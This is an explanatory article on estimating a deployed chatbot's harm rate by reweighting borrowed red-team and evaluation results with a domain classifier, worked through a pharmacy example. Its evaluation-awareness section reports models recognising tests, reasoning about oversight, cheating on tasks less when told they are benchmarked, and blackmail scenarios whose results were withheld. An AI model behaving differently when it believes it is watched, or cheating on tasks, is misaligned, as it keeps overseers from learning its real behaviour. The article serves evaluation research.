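# Reusing safety evaluations across AI deployments by importance weighting with a domain classifier

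## Estimating a harm rate from too few target conversations

A safety evaluation tests how often, and in what circumstances, an AI model produces harmful output. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run these tests before they release a model and often afterwards. The model answers a set of inputs, and a person or a second model judges the answers. Importance weighting with a domain classifier is a statistical method for reusing old results from these tests. It suits a developer that has few judged conversations from the deployment it cares about and many from other places. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, converts the classifier's probabilities into weights, and uses the weighted outside results to estimate how often harm occurs in its own deployment.

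Many of those outside results come from red-teaming. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) describes how people write a wide variety of prompts meant to draw harmful or objectionable content out of a model, and the developer uses them to characterise the worst case. Because the prompts are meant to cause failures, red-team data contain many failures but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet one.

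The measured harm rate depends on how answers are graded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, raises the rate with no change in the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fixed a grading model's instructions for each category of misbehaviour in advance, and they present every rate as the output of that procedure, imperfections included. Anyone who moves results between deployments also needs to keep the grading rule fixed, because two rules define two different harms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer) fail because researchers compare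 unlike things or rely on measurements of low validity.

The harm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, the document that accompanied its release. On 328 held-out prompts, the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal in four cases. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the one users experience. The unit used here is therefore the conversation, which consists of one input, one output and one grade.

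That leaves the deployment itself. Williams and colleagues represent it as a probability distribution over conversation prefixes, a prefix being everything up to and including the user's latest message. On this view a homework tutor and a coding assistant built on the same model are two distributions, and each has its own harm rate. Call the deployment whose harm rate the developer wants the target. Write p_T(x) for the probability of input x in the target, and h(x) for the probability that the model's output on x counts as harmful under the fixed grading rule. The target harm rate is

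sum over all x of p_T(x) × h(x),

which is the average risk of a conversation picked at random from the target. The source is any other distribution that supplies graded conversations, red-team sets included. Its harm rate has the same form, with p_S(x) in place of p_T(x).

Besides its graded source conversations, a developer in this position typically has a small number of graded target conversations and a much larger number of ungraded ones in its logs. The ungraded conversations show what users ask but not how often the answers do harm.

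### The pharmacy example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for pharmacy customers. Pharmacists have graded 500 of its conversations, and another 20,000 in the logs are ungraded. The company can also use 10,000 graded conversations from a source that mixes other deployments with red-team exercises. There are three kinds of conversation, and each has the same probability of harm wherever it occurs. The table shows expected counts.

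| Kind of conversation | Probability of harm | Share of target | Among 500 graded target | Among 20,000 ungraded target | Share of source | Among 10,000 graded source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0 | 90% | 450 | 18,000 | 45% | 4,500 |
| Ambiguous dosage questions | 0.001 | 9% | 45 | 1,800 | 15% | 1,500 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 0.05 | 1% | 5 | 200 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Expected harmful conversations | | | 0.3 | 12, all unseen | | 201.5 |

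A real company would not know the harm probabilities and would have to guess at the kinds of conversation. This example gives both, so we can calculate the target harm rate as 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00059, or one harmful conversation in about 1,700. Misuse attempts make up 1% of the traffic and cause 85% of the harm. The source harm rate is 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02015, so a company that averaged the borrowed grades would overstate its harm rate by a factor of about 34.

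Gaps of this size, and larger ones, occur in practice. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the rate of each kind of disallowed content in production with the rate on "Challenging Prompts", a set of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Harassment appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns in production and in 21.0% of the answers to challenging prompts, about 330 times as often. No single constant can convert adversarial rates to production rates, because the ratio varies by category. It is about 60 for sexual content and over 1,200 for violence, while extremist content occurred in production but scored 0.0% on the challenging prompts. The two rates can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in production but rose from 1.8%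 to 4.1% on the challenging prompts.

### What 500 graded conversations can establish

The company could ignore the source and estimate the harm rate from its 500 graded target conversations alone. They come from the right distribution, but there are too few of them to measure a true rate of 0.059%, because the estimate can only be a multiple of 1/500, or 0.2%. Each conversation is harmless with probability 0.99941, so the chance that all 500 are harmless is 0.99941 to the power 500, or about 74%, and the company would then estimate a harm rate of zero. About 22% of the time, exactly one conversation is harmful and the estimate is 0.2%, more than three times the true rate.

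A clean sheet does put a ceiling on the harm rate, and the standard way to find it is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Suppose n independent conversations produce no harm. If the true rate is p, the probability of that outcome is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sheet would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

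n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. If none of the 500 conversations is harmful, the company can conclude only that its harm rate is probably below 0.6%, which is about ten times the true rate of 0.059%.

Public test sets are also too small to rule out low failure rates. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 adversarial prompts, and Kaur computes an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate of a model that passes them all. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. Much lower rates require far more data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had models answer roughly 100,000 public chat conversations. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one failure of a kind whose true rate is 0.003%.

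Kaur also calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.0005. Finding no harm in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so someone who began with even odds should end with odds of 0.77 to 1 for the higher rate. This is weak evidence, and it gets weaker for rarer harms with the same number of prompts.

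All of this assumes that conversations are independent, but real ones come in clusters. One customer may ask five versions of the same question, and test-set prompts often share a template. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The pharmacy's 500 conversations would then be equivalent to about 263 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this substitution as only a rough guide, but there is no doubt that clustering raises the ceiling.

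The simplest remedy is to grade more target conversations. If the pharmacists graded all 20,000 logged conversations, they would find about 12 harmful ones. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is about one over the square root of that number, or 29%, which is small enough for the estimate to be usable. Grading this many may also be practical where a model can grade reliably. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to analyse about 1.3 million conversations. A developer who can do this has much less reason to reuse another deployment's evaluation. The case for reuse is strongest where each grade requires an expert's time, or where the deployment is too new or too small to have produced many conversations.

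### The idea of weighting and its history

Weighting is meant to correct the source's distortion while keeping its large sample. Misuse attempts make up 40% of the source but 1% of the target, so each one in the source should count for a fortieth. Ordinary questions are half as common in the source as in the target, so each should count double. A weighted average of the source grades then estimates the target harm rate, provided that a given input carries the same risk in both places and the source contains every kind of input found in the target. The company does not know the shares, so it needs the 20,000 ungraded conversations. It does not have to grade them to train a classifier on them and the source inputs.

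Some condition of this sort is unavoidable. As Kaur observes, a test that finds no harmful answers places no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test and deployment distributions. The harm might come from inputs that testers rarely tried but users send often.

The arithmetic is much older than language models. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published a way to estimate a population average from a survey that is more likely to reach some people than others, by weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability that the person entered the sample. Physicists simulating the movement of particles had a similar idea by 1949. They deliberately oversampled rare, informative paths and corrected for it afterwards. This method is called importance sampling, and Kloek and van Dijk usually get the credit for bringing it into statistics in 1978. Related survey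 methods are still used for online content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how common policy-violating content is from a probability sample.

In a designed survey or simulation, whoever draws the sample sets the sampling probabilities and so knows the weights. With a borrowed evaluation, the weights aren't known in this way, because no one assembled the red-team set as a sample of the pharmacy's customers.

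The problem also arises in machine learning. In a 2000 paper on prediction, Hidetoshi Shimodaira considered a model fitted to inputs from one distribution and used on inputs from another, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) credits Shimodaira with introducing this assumption, called covariate shift. Shimodaira weighted each source observation by the density ratio, which is how many times more probable its input is in the target than in the source. This ratio is usually unknown, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) lists several papers from 2007 to 2009 that estimate it from the two sets of inputs. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier. Adil and Błasiok reduce covariate shift to the task of estimating the target average of an unknown bounded function from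 labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the function is harm, this is the pharmacy's problem, except that the pharmacy also has 500 target grades.

### Published tests of the method

No one appears to have published a test of the whole method, which uses classifier weights to pool red-team results across AI deployments and estimate a rare harm. Different groups have tested its parts separately.

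The closest work is by Zollo and colleagues, who had 40,000 ordinary chat conversations with toxicity scores and 38,961 red-team prompts without scores. They trained a domain classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text, to carry the scores from the first set to the second. They wanted an upper bound on the median toxicity of one chatbot's answers to the red-team prompts. The bound computed from the chat data alone was 0.00078, which was too low, since the measured median was 0.00083. The weighted bound of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly nineteen times the measured median. This result is encouraging for the method, but the pharmacy would have to carry scores in the opposite direction, from red-team data to ordinary use. It also needs a measure other than the median, which would not reveal a harm that occurs once in 1,700 conversations.

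Studies of other problems have tested other parts of the method. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reweighted existing programming benchmarks to predict how four language models would score on new ones, with an average absolute error of 1.1% on code correctness. That error is small relative to a typical benchmark score but far larger than the pharmacy's entire harm rate. They modelled the two prompt distributions separately, without a classifier. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the classifier method to make panels of simulated consumers resemble a firm's real customers. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), an estimator that corrects for covariate shift and missing outcomes tracked the target risk better than standard procedures did on partly simulated intensive-care data.

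The least encouraging result comes from the setting most like AI safety testing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports using such weights on models that screen text for harmful content. For three of those models, the domain classifier separated source from target perfectly and every weight fell to the minimum allowed. Because the weights were then all equal, they could not correct for the difference between source and target.

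## The assumption that the same input carries the same risk everywhere

Even perfect weights would not guarantee a correct harm rate, because weighting changes how much each source grade counts but not the grade itself. A short derivation shows where the estimate relies on the covariate-shift assumption.

### The weighting identity

Let Y be 1 if a conversation's output counts as harmful and 0 if it does not, so that the average of Y over a distribution is its harm rate. Write h_T(x) for the probability that input x leads to harm in the target, and h_S(x) for the same probability in the source. Then:

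target mean of Y

= sum over x of p_T(x) × h_T(x) (definition of the target harm rate)

= sum over x of p_T(x) × h_S(x) (covariate-shift assumption: h_T(x) = h_S(x))

= sum over x of p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × h_S(x) (the source covers the target, so p_S(x) is never zero where it matters)

= sum over x of p_S(x) × w(x) × h_S(x) (definition of the weight)

= source mean of w(X)Y

The last step holds because w(x) is a fixed number once x is known, so the average of w(x)Y over the model's possible outputs is w(x) × h_S(x). *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general version in which any measure of error can replace Y. The paper studies whether an AI judge's confidence scores stay reliable when the task changes, and its proof needs the same two conditions.

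In the pharmacy example, the identity gives the right answer:

| Kind of conversation | Weight | Expected harmful among 10,000 source | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous dosage questions | 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 201.5 | 5.9 |

Dividing 5.9 by 10,000 gives 0.00059, the true target harm rate.

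If the covariate-shift assumption is false, the weighted average settles on the wrong number. Its error is

sum over x of p_T(x) × [h_S(x) − h_T(x)],

and collecting more source data does not reduce it. Even a tiny difference in risk matters if it affects common inputs. Suppose that ordinary questions, harmless in the source, lead to harm once in 1,000 times at the pharmacy. They make up 90% of its traffic, so the true harm rate would be 0.00149, while the weighted estimate would stay at 0.00059.

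### What counts as the same input

Whether the assumption is plausible depends on what x includes. Afrin and Shihab define X as everything their AI judge receives: the prompt, the candidate answer and the reference answer. They also require the judge's score to be a fixed function of X, so if the judge uses a random seed, X must include the seed. For a harm rate, the equivalent is everything that affects the output or its grade, which means the user's message, the earlier conversation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools and their results, the model version, the sampling settings that control randomness, and the grading rule. The developer must either keep each of these the same in source and target or record it in x.

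If x contains the complete input, the assumption is true almost by definition, because the same model with the same settings and the same text has the same chance of producing a harmful output wherever it runs. But complete inputs rarely recur. If every source conversation starts with a system prompt that the pharmacy never uses, the source contains none of the pharmacy's inputs, and the derivation fails because it divides by p_S(x), which is zero for those inputs. The developer can leave the system prompt out of x, but must then argue that it does not affect the risk.

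The pharmacy's three kinds of conversation are a very coarse x. A practised red-teamer's elaborate deception falls in the same class as a customer's clumsy request for too many sleeping pills, and in the example each is assumed to carry a risk of 0.05. In practice the red-teamer would probably succeed more often. Weighting by kind alone would then overstate the risk from customers, even though the model treats any given text the same way in both places.

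**The same question under two system prompts.** The pharmacy might instruct its chatbot to answer dosage questions in full, while a source chatbot is instructed to refer them to a doctor. Both could receive the question "How many of these can I take at once?", but their answers would differ, and so would the risk. The pharmacy could make the risks comparable by having its own chatbot answer the source questions under its own system prompt. The new answers would then need new grades, and where pharmacists do the grading, avoiding that work was the main reason to reuse the source evaluation.

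Stored grades of an earlier model's answers can overstate or understate the risk of a newer model. Williams and colleagues found that in production, the rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, while false claims of first-hand experience fell from 49.0 to 34.5. Users' requests may have changed between the two releases, so the new model may not explain all of these differences. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, and OpenAI was updating system prompts during that time.

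Sampling settings and tools are easier to overlook. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversation prefixes from its own production traffic again, and for some categories the rate of misbehaviour was still far from the production rate. They suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one used in production. They also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a request made while the pharmacy's stock database is down is not the same input as that request on a normal day.

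**A red-teamer who adapts.** Red-teamers read the model's reply and choose their next message accordingly, so later inputs depend on earlier outputs. Take a conversation in which the user writes u1, the model replies a1, the user writes u2 and the model gives the answer to be graded. The input is everything before that answer. Let q_T and q_S be the probabilities that a target or source user writes a given message. The model's probability of replying a1 is the same in both places if the model and its settings are the same, so it cancels out of the ratio:

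w = [q_T(u1) / q_S(u1)] × [q_T(u2 given u1, a1) / q_S(u2 given u1, a1)]

The correct weight therefore depends on every message the user sends. If a red-teamer is three times as likely as a customer to write each of five successive messages, the weight is 1/3^5, or 1/243. A developer who weights by the opening message alone will miss differences in the later ones. Customers and red-teamers may open with the same question equally often, which gives the conversation a weight of 1, but the customers leave after one reply and the red-teamers rephrase until an unsafe answer gets through. The developer then estimates risk as if customers were equally persistent. If the earlier replies came from a different model, the weight must also account for those replies, because their probabilities no longer cancel. Williams and colleagues avoid some of these problems by regenerating only the next answer to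 a real conversation, but they acknowledge that the method may miss how users adapt to a new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

A pharmacist may count an answer as harmful because it omits a warning about liver disease, where a general red-team grader would pass it. A comparison in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is unsafe to measure how far two graders disagree on one set of conversations and use that to correct for their disagreement on another. The study gave harmful requests to 35 open-weight models and graded the answers both with a language model and by keyword search. On the original requests, the two methods gave almost the same average compliance rate, 18.0% and 17.9%. When the prompt also told the model that the situation was real, the rate was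 12.2% with the language model grader and 17.3% with keyword search. A developer who had compared the graders only on the original requests would have wrongly concluded that they were interchangeable.

Differences in grading are the easiest of these to correct, because the developer can regrade stored outputs under the target's rule without running the model again. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's rates on the challenging prompts because OpenAI's graders had changed after the original results came out.

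### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model computes its answer from its input, so the input must contain cues that distinguish the two, such as an exam-style question or an implausible scenario. If x records the subject of a request but not these cues, two conversations with the same x can carry different risks, which violates the covariate-shift assumption. Adding the cues to x does not fix the estimate if every test contains them and real use never does, because the source then does not cover the target.

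Williams and colleagues showed in July 2026 how easy tests can be to recognise. They gave complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from production. This detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The evaluations included public and private tests of both capabilities and alignment. The detector's written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the production conversations it mislabelled, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

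These figures show that the transcripts contain enough information to tell tests from real use. The detector was a separate instance that was given the whole transcript and asked directly about it, so the figures do not show that the model made the distinction while it was answering. They also do not measure any change in behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still answer exactly as it would in production, and the source grades would then still be good evidence about the target.

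Two other measurements in the same study come closer to behaviour. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.20% to 26.80% of samples from those evaluations, compared with 0.018% in production. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12%. Automated monitors judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments, but they were judging the model's written reasoning, not comparing what the model does with and without the cue.

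Detection also varies with the model and the material. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts from evaluations and real deployments. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance but far from the near-perfect separation at OpenAI. Li and colleagues distinguish this ability from a model's tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. They did not measure that tendency.

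A developer cannot rule out awareness by reading what the model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of six open-weight models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale with each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. This weak relationship could also mean that the signal partly reflects something other than awareness, such as the style of the prompts.

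The most important evidence for weighting comes from experiments that change only how a task is framed. Nayan and colleagues ran 2,587 matched pairs of prompts through one small reasoning model. It refused outright 16.5% of the tasks described as real and 10.7% of those described as hypothetical, but complied with nearly the same share of each, 11.2% and 11.4%. Most of the difference in refusals was offset by ambiguous answers, so whether the harm rate changed depends on how the grading rule treats those. Across their 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance more, to 12.2%, which fits poorly with their conclusion that tests make models look safer than they are.

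In larger systems, the error can go in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable production situations, so evaluation results would have overstated the harm. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving performance in opposite directions. This suggests that a model's performance depends more on what it believes an evaluation is testing than on whether it believes it is being evaluated.

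Merely mentioning a test may change a newer model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. The experiment added one line before a task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The experiment used a single environment, chosen because models cheat in it. If recognising a red-team exercise reduced the pharmacy chatbot's compliance with misuse attempts by the same factor as the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, the source grades would show a true risk of 0.05 as about 0.01. Even with perfect weights, the weighted estimate would then be about 0.00019, a third of the true harm rate.

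Anthropic has found signs of this problem in its own tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (a report that accompanies a new model), which says that suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. In 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this percentage gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and a developer would need both to correct a borrowed harm rate. Anthropic has sometimes declined to rely on such data. It withheld full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often remarked that it was in a test that Anthropic did not trust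 the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Label shift and conditional shift

Density-ratio weights are designed for a change in the inputs. Two other kinds of change call for different treatment.

Under label shift, the share of harmful conversations changes, but the harmful ones still look like other harmful ones and the harmless like other harmless ones. In symbols, P(Y) differs between source and target while P(X|Y) stays the same. This happens when someone selects conversations by their outcome. Suppose the pharmacy's source were an archive made up half of harmful and half of harmless conversations, both drawn at random from traffic exactly like its own. Within that archive, about 99% of misuse attempts are harmful instead of 5%, and about 63% of ambiguous dosage questions instead of 0.1%. Weighting by input restores the correct mix of questions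 but keeps these inflated risks:

0.09 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.067

The estimate is more than 110 times the true harm rate. A red-team archive that keeps mainly successful attacks would cause the same kind of error. Rerunning the prompts and grading the new outputs removes the error, because the old outcomes then affect only which inputs are in the archive.

Label shift has its own correction. Misuse attempts make up 84.75% of the archive's harmful conversations and 0.9506% of its harmless ones, and the logs show that they make up 1% of the target. If r is the target harm rate, then

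r × 0.8475 + (1 − r) × 0.009506 = 0.01,

which gives r ≈ 0.00059, the right answer, without a single target grade. Unfortunately the calculation rests on the small difference between 0.01 and 0.009506, about 0.0005. In a sample of 20,000 logged conversations, the observed share of misuse attempts has a standard error of about 0.0007, so chance would swamp the result. The correction works better for common outcomes than for rare harms.

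Under conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the pharmacy revises its system prompt, which is not part of x, and the risk from misuse attempts rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while customers keep asking the same questions. If the company uses last month's graded conversations as its source, every weight is 1 and the estimate is still 0.00059, although the true rate is now 0.00109. A domain classifier would find no difference between the two months' inputs, so the company would get no warning. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct this error. When Afrin and Shihab built a purely conditional shift into test data, weighting made practically no difference.

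A weighted estimate can be bad even when the same input carries the same risk in both deployments. Afrin and Shihab give three possible reasons: the source may not cover the target, the estimated weights may be wrong, or the sample may be too small.

### Why ungraded target data cannot settle the question

Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can, in general, test the covariate-shift assumption using ungraded conversations like the company's 20,000. They imagine two worlds that produce the same graded source data and the same ungraded target data. In both, every target conversation has the same input and the same judge's score, but the answer is correct with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. Any procedure receives identical data in both worlds and so returns the same number, q. The two correct values are 1/2 apart, so q must be wrong by at least 1/4 in at least one of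 the worlds.

Their proposition is about the reliability of a judge's confidence scores, but the argument also applies to harm rates. Suppose that misuse attempts at the pharmacy carry a risk of 0.05 in world A, as they do in the source, and 0.25 in world B, where the chatbot is more cautious in red-team exercises than with customers. The harm rate is then 0.00059 in A and 0.00259 in B. The source grades and the customers' questions are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these gives the same estimate for both. The best such estimate is the midpoint, 0.00159, which is wrong by 0.001 in either world, more than the entire harm rate in A. The risk differs fivefold between the two worlds, about as much as Fable 5.2's cheating changed when a single line was added.

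To tell which of the two worlds it is in, the company needs either graded conversations from the target or knowledge of how both sets of conversations were produced. It might know, for example, that the same model answered both under the same system prompt and that nothing in the red-team inputs revealed to the model that it was being tested. More source data or a longer log would not help, because the two worlds would still produce identical data.

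## Turning a domain classifier into weights

Even if the same input carries the same risk in both deployments, the pharmacy still has to find its weights. Complete inputs rarely recur, so it can't get the weights by counting. A domain classifier instead learns which features of a message are more common in the target deployment.

### From probabilities to weights

Mix n_target inputs from the target with n_source inputs from the source, and let c(x) be the probability that input x in this mixture came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

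c(x) = n_target × p_T(x) / [n_target × p_T(x) + n_source × p_S(x)].

The probability that x came from the source, 1 − c(x), has the same denominator, with n_source × p_S(x) on top. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that x came from the target, and the denominator cancels:

c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = (n_target / n_source) × p_T(x) / p_S(x).

The last fraction is the weight, so

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × c(x) / [1 − c(x)].

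The pharmacy has 20,000 ungraded target inputs and 10,000 source inputs, so the first factor is 0.5:

| Kind of conversation | Target inputs | Source inputs | c(x) | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 18,000 | 4,500 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 |
| Ambiguous dosage questions | 1,800 | 1,500 | 0.545 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 200 | 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

These are the weights that gave the correct harm rate earlier. If the company forgot the first factor, every weight would double and the estimate would be 0.00118 instead of 0.00059. It is also easy to apply the factor when it isn't needed. Many software packages can balance the two classes during training, which has the same effect as equal sample sizes. The odds for a misuse attempt are then already 0.025, and halving them would make the weight too small.

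### The procedure

1. Embed the inputs. The developer converts everything that counts as x into a list of numbers, using the same embedding model for source and target.
2. Split both sets into folds, usually five or ten. Conversations from one customer, or prompts built on one template, belong in the same fold.
3. Train the classifier on all folds except one, using the logistic loss. This loss is −ln c(x) for a target input and −ln(1 − c(x)) for a source input.
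4. Predict c(x) for the fold left out, and repeat until every input has a prediction.
5. Calibrate the predictions, so that among inputs with a prediction of 0.2, about 20% really come from the target.
6. Convert the calibrated predictions for the source inputs into weights with the formula above, including the sample ratio.
7. Decide whether to clip large weights and whether to normalise.
8. Multiply each source grade by its weight and average.

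The logistic loss suits this purpose because correct probabilities minimize its average. If a share q of the inputs of one kind comes from the target, a classifier that predicts a probability c for all of them has an average loss of −q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c), which is smallest when c = q.

Afrin and Shihab used a shorter version of this procedure in their study of AI judges. They represented each question by the words and word pairs it contained, trained a logistic regression, clipped the weights at their 95th percentile and divided them by their mean. They skipped the folds because they had only 24 source and 16 target items per comparison. Their weighting code worked on shifts they had built into the data but failed on real changes of task. They traced the failure to how they had represented the text.

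### Why the predictions must come from held-out data

A flexible classifier can partly memorise its training data, and it then gives the source inputs it trained on a lower c(x) than it would give new inputs of the same kind. The weights are computed for those same source inputs, so they come out too small. A classifier that memorised all its training data would predict zero for every source input, which would make the estimated harm rate zero too.

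Partial memorising is harder to notice. Suppose it halves c(x) for every source input in the pharmacy example. The weights fall from 2, 0.6 and 0.025 to 0.333, 0.188 and 0.012, and the estimated harm rate falls to 0.00027, less than half the true rate. Rescaling the weights to average 1 makes the estimate less accurate, raising it to 0.0015, two and a half times the true rate, because the ordinary questions have lost a larger share of their weight than the misuse attempts have.

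Steps 2 to 4 amount to cross-fitting, which prevents this by taking each input's prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. For each fold number, Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, remove that fold from both the source and target data, train on the rest, and weight only the source items in the removed fold. Every source item still contributes to the final estimate, which matters when there are few harmful conversations. The folds protect against memorising only if they are separate. If a red-team template appears in all five folds with small changes of wording, the classifier has in effect trained on the held-out items.

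### Calibration matters more than accuracy

Suppose the pharmacy's classifier predicts 0.07 for misuse attempts instead of 0.048. By the usual measures it is as good as before. It still assigns every misuse attempt to the source, so its accuracy stays at 79%, and its average logistic loss rises by only about 0.1%. But the weight of a misuse attempt is now 0.5 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.0376, which is half as large again as it should be, and the estimated harm rate is

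0.15 × 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.0376 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00084,

or 43% too high. When c(x) is small, the weight is nearly proportional to it, so an error of two percentage points can be a large relative error.

Small prediction errors also distort the weights when predictions are close to 1. With the pharmacy's sample sizes, a prediction of 0.98 gives a weight of 24.5 and a prediction of 0.99 gives 49.5. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies the equivalent problem in medical and social research, where the weight is one divided by the probability that a person received a treatment. The paper points out that the usual measure of calibration, the average squared gap between predicted and actual probabilities, is insensitive to the cases that produce very large weights, so a model can look well calibrated and still yield poor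 weights.

Their remedy is isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the held-out predictions. It sorts the inputs by predicted probability, merges neighbours into groups, and replaces each group's predictions with the share of its members that come from the target. If the classifier gave all 4,200 misuse attempts, 200 of which came from the target, a prediction of 0.07, isotonic regression would replace it with 200/4,200, or 0.048. The method has no settings to tune, and van der Laan and colleagues apply it once to all the cross-fitted predictions rather than once per fold.

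The weight is more precise when the target logs contain more misuse attempts. With 200 attempts, its relative standard error is about 7%. If the company had logged 1,000 conversations instead of 20,000, it would expect only 10 attempts, and the error would be about 32%. This is a good reason to use as many ungraded conversations as possible.

Some classifiers need no correction. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, a 2019 paper on image and data generators, reports that its binary classifiers were highly calibrated by default, perhaps because the task needed only simple networks. A developer can check calibration with a plot that compares the classifier's predicted probabilities with observed class frequencies on held-out data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes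 how to derive a correction from such a plot, even when the classifier's ratio is a poor approximation of the true one.

Calibration alone does not make the weights right. Suppose the classifier gives ambiguous dosage questions and misuse attempts the same score. Together they make up 2,000 target inputs and 5,500 source inputs, so the calibrated prediction is 0.267 and the weight is 0.18. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated harm rate is 0.0037, more than six times the true rate, because the misuse attempts get far too much weight. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) states that the classifier's score must rise and fall with the true ratio for calibration to recover the exact ratio. A score that is the same for inputs with different ratios does not meet this condition.

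The classifier therefore has to separate inputs that differ in both weight and risk, and whether it can depends on the features it receives. Other distinctions do not affect the estimated harm rate. For example, separating questions about opening hours from questions about loyalty cards might improve the classifier's accuracy, but both kinds of question are harmless.
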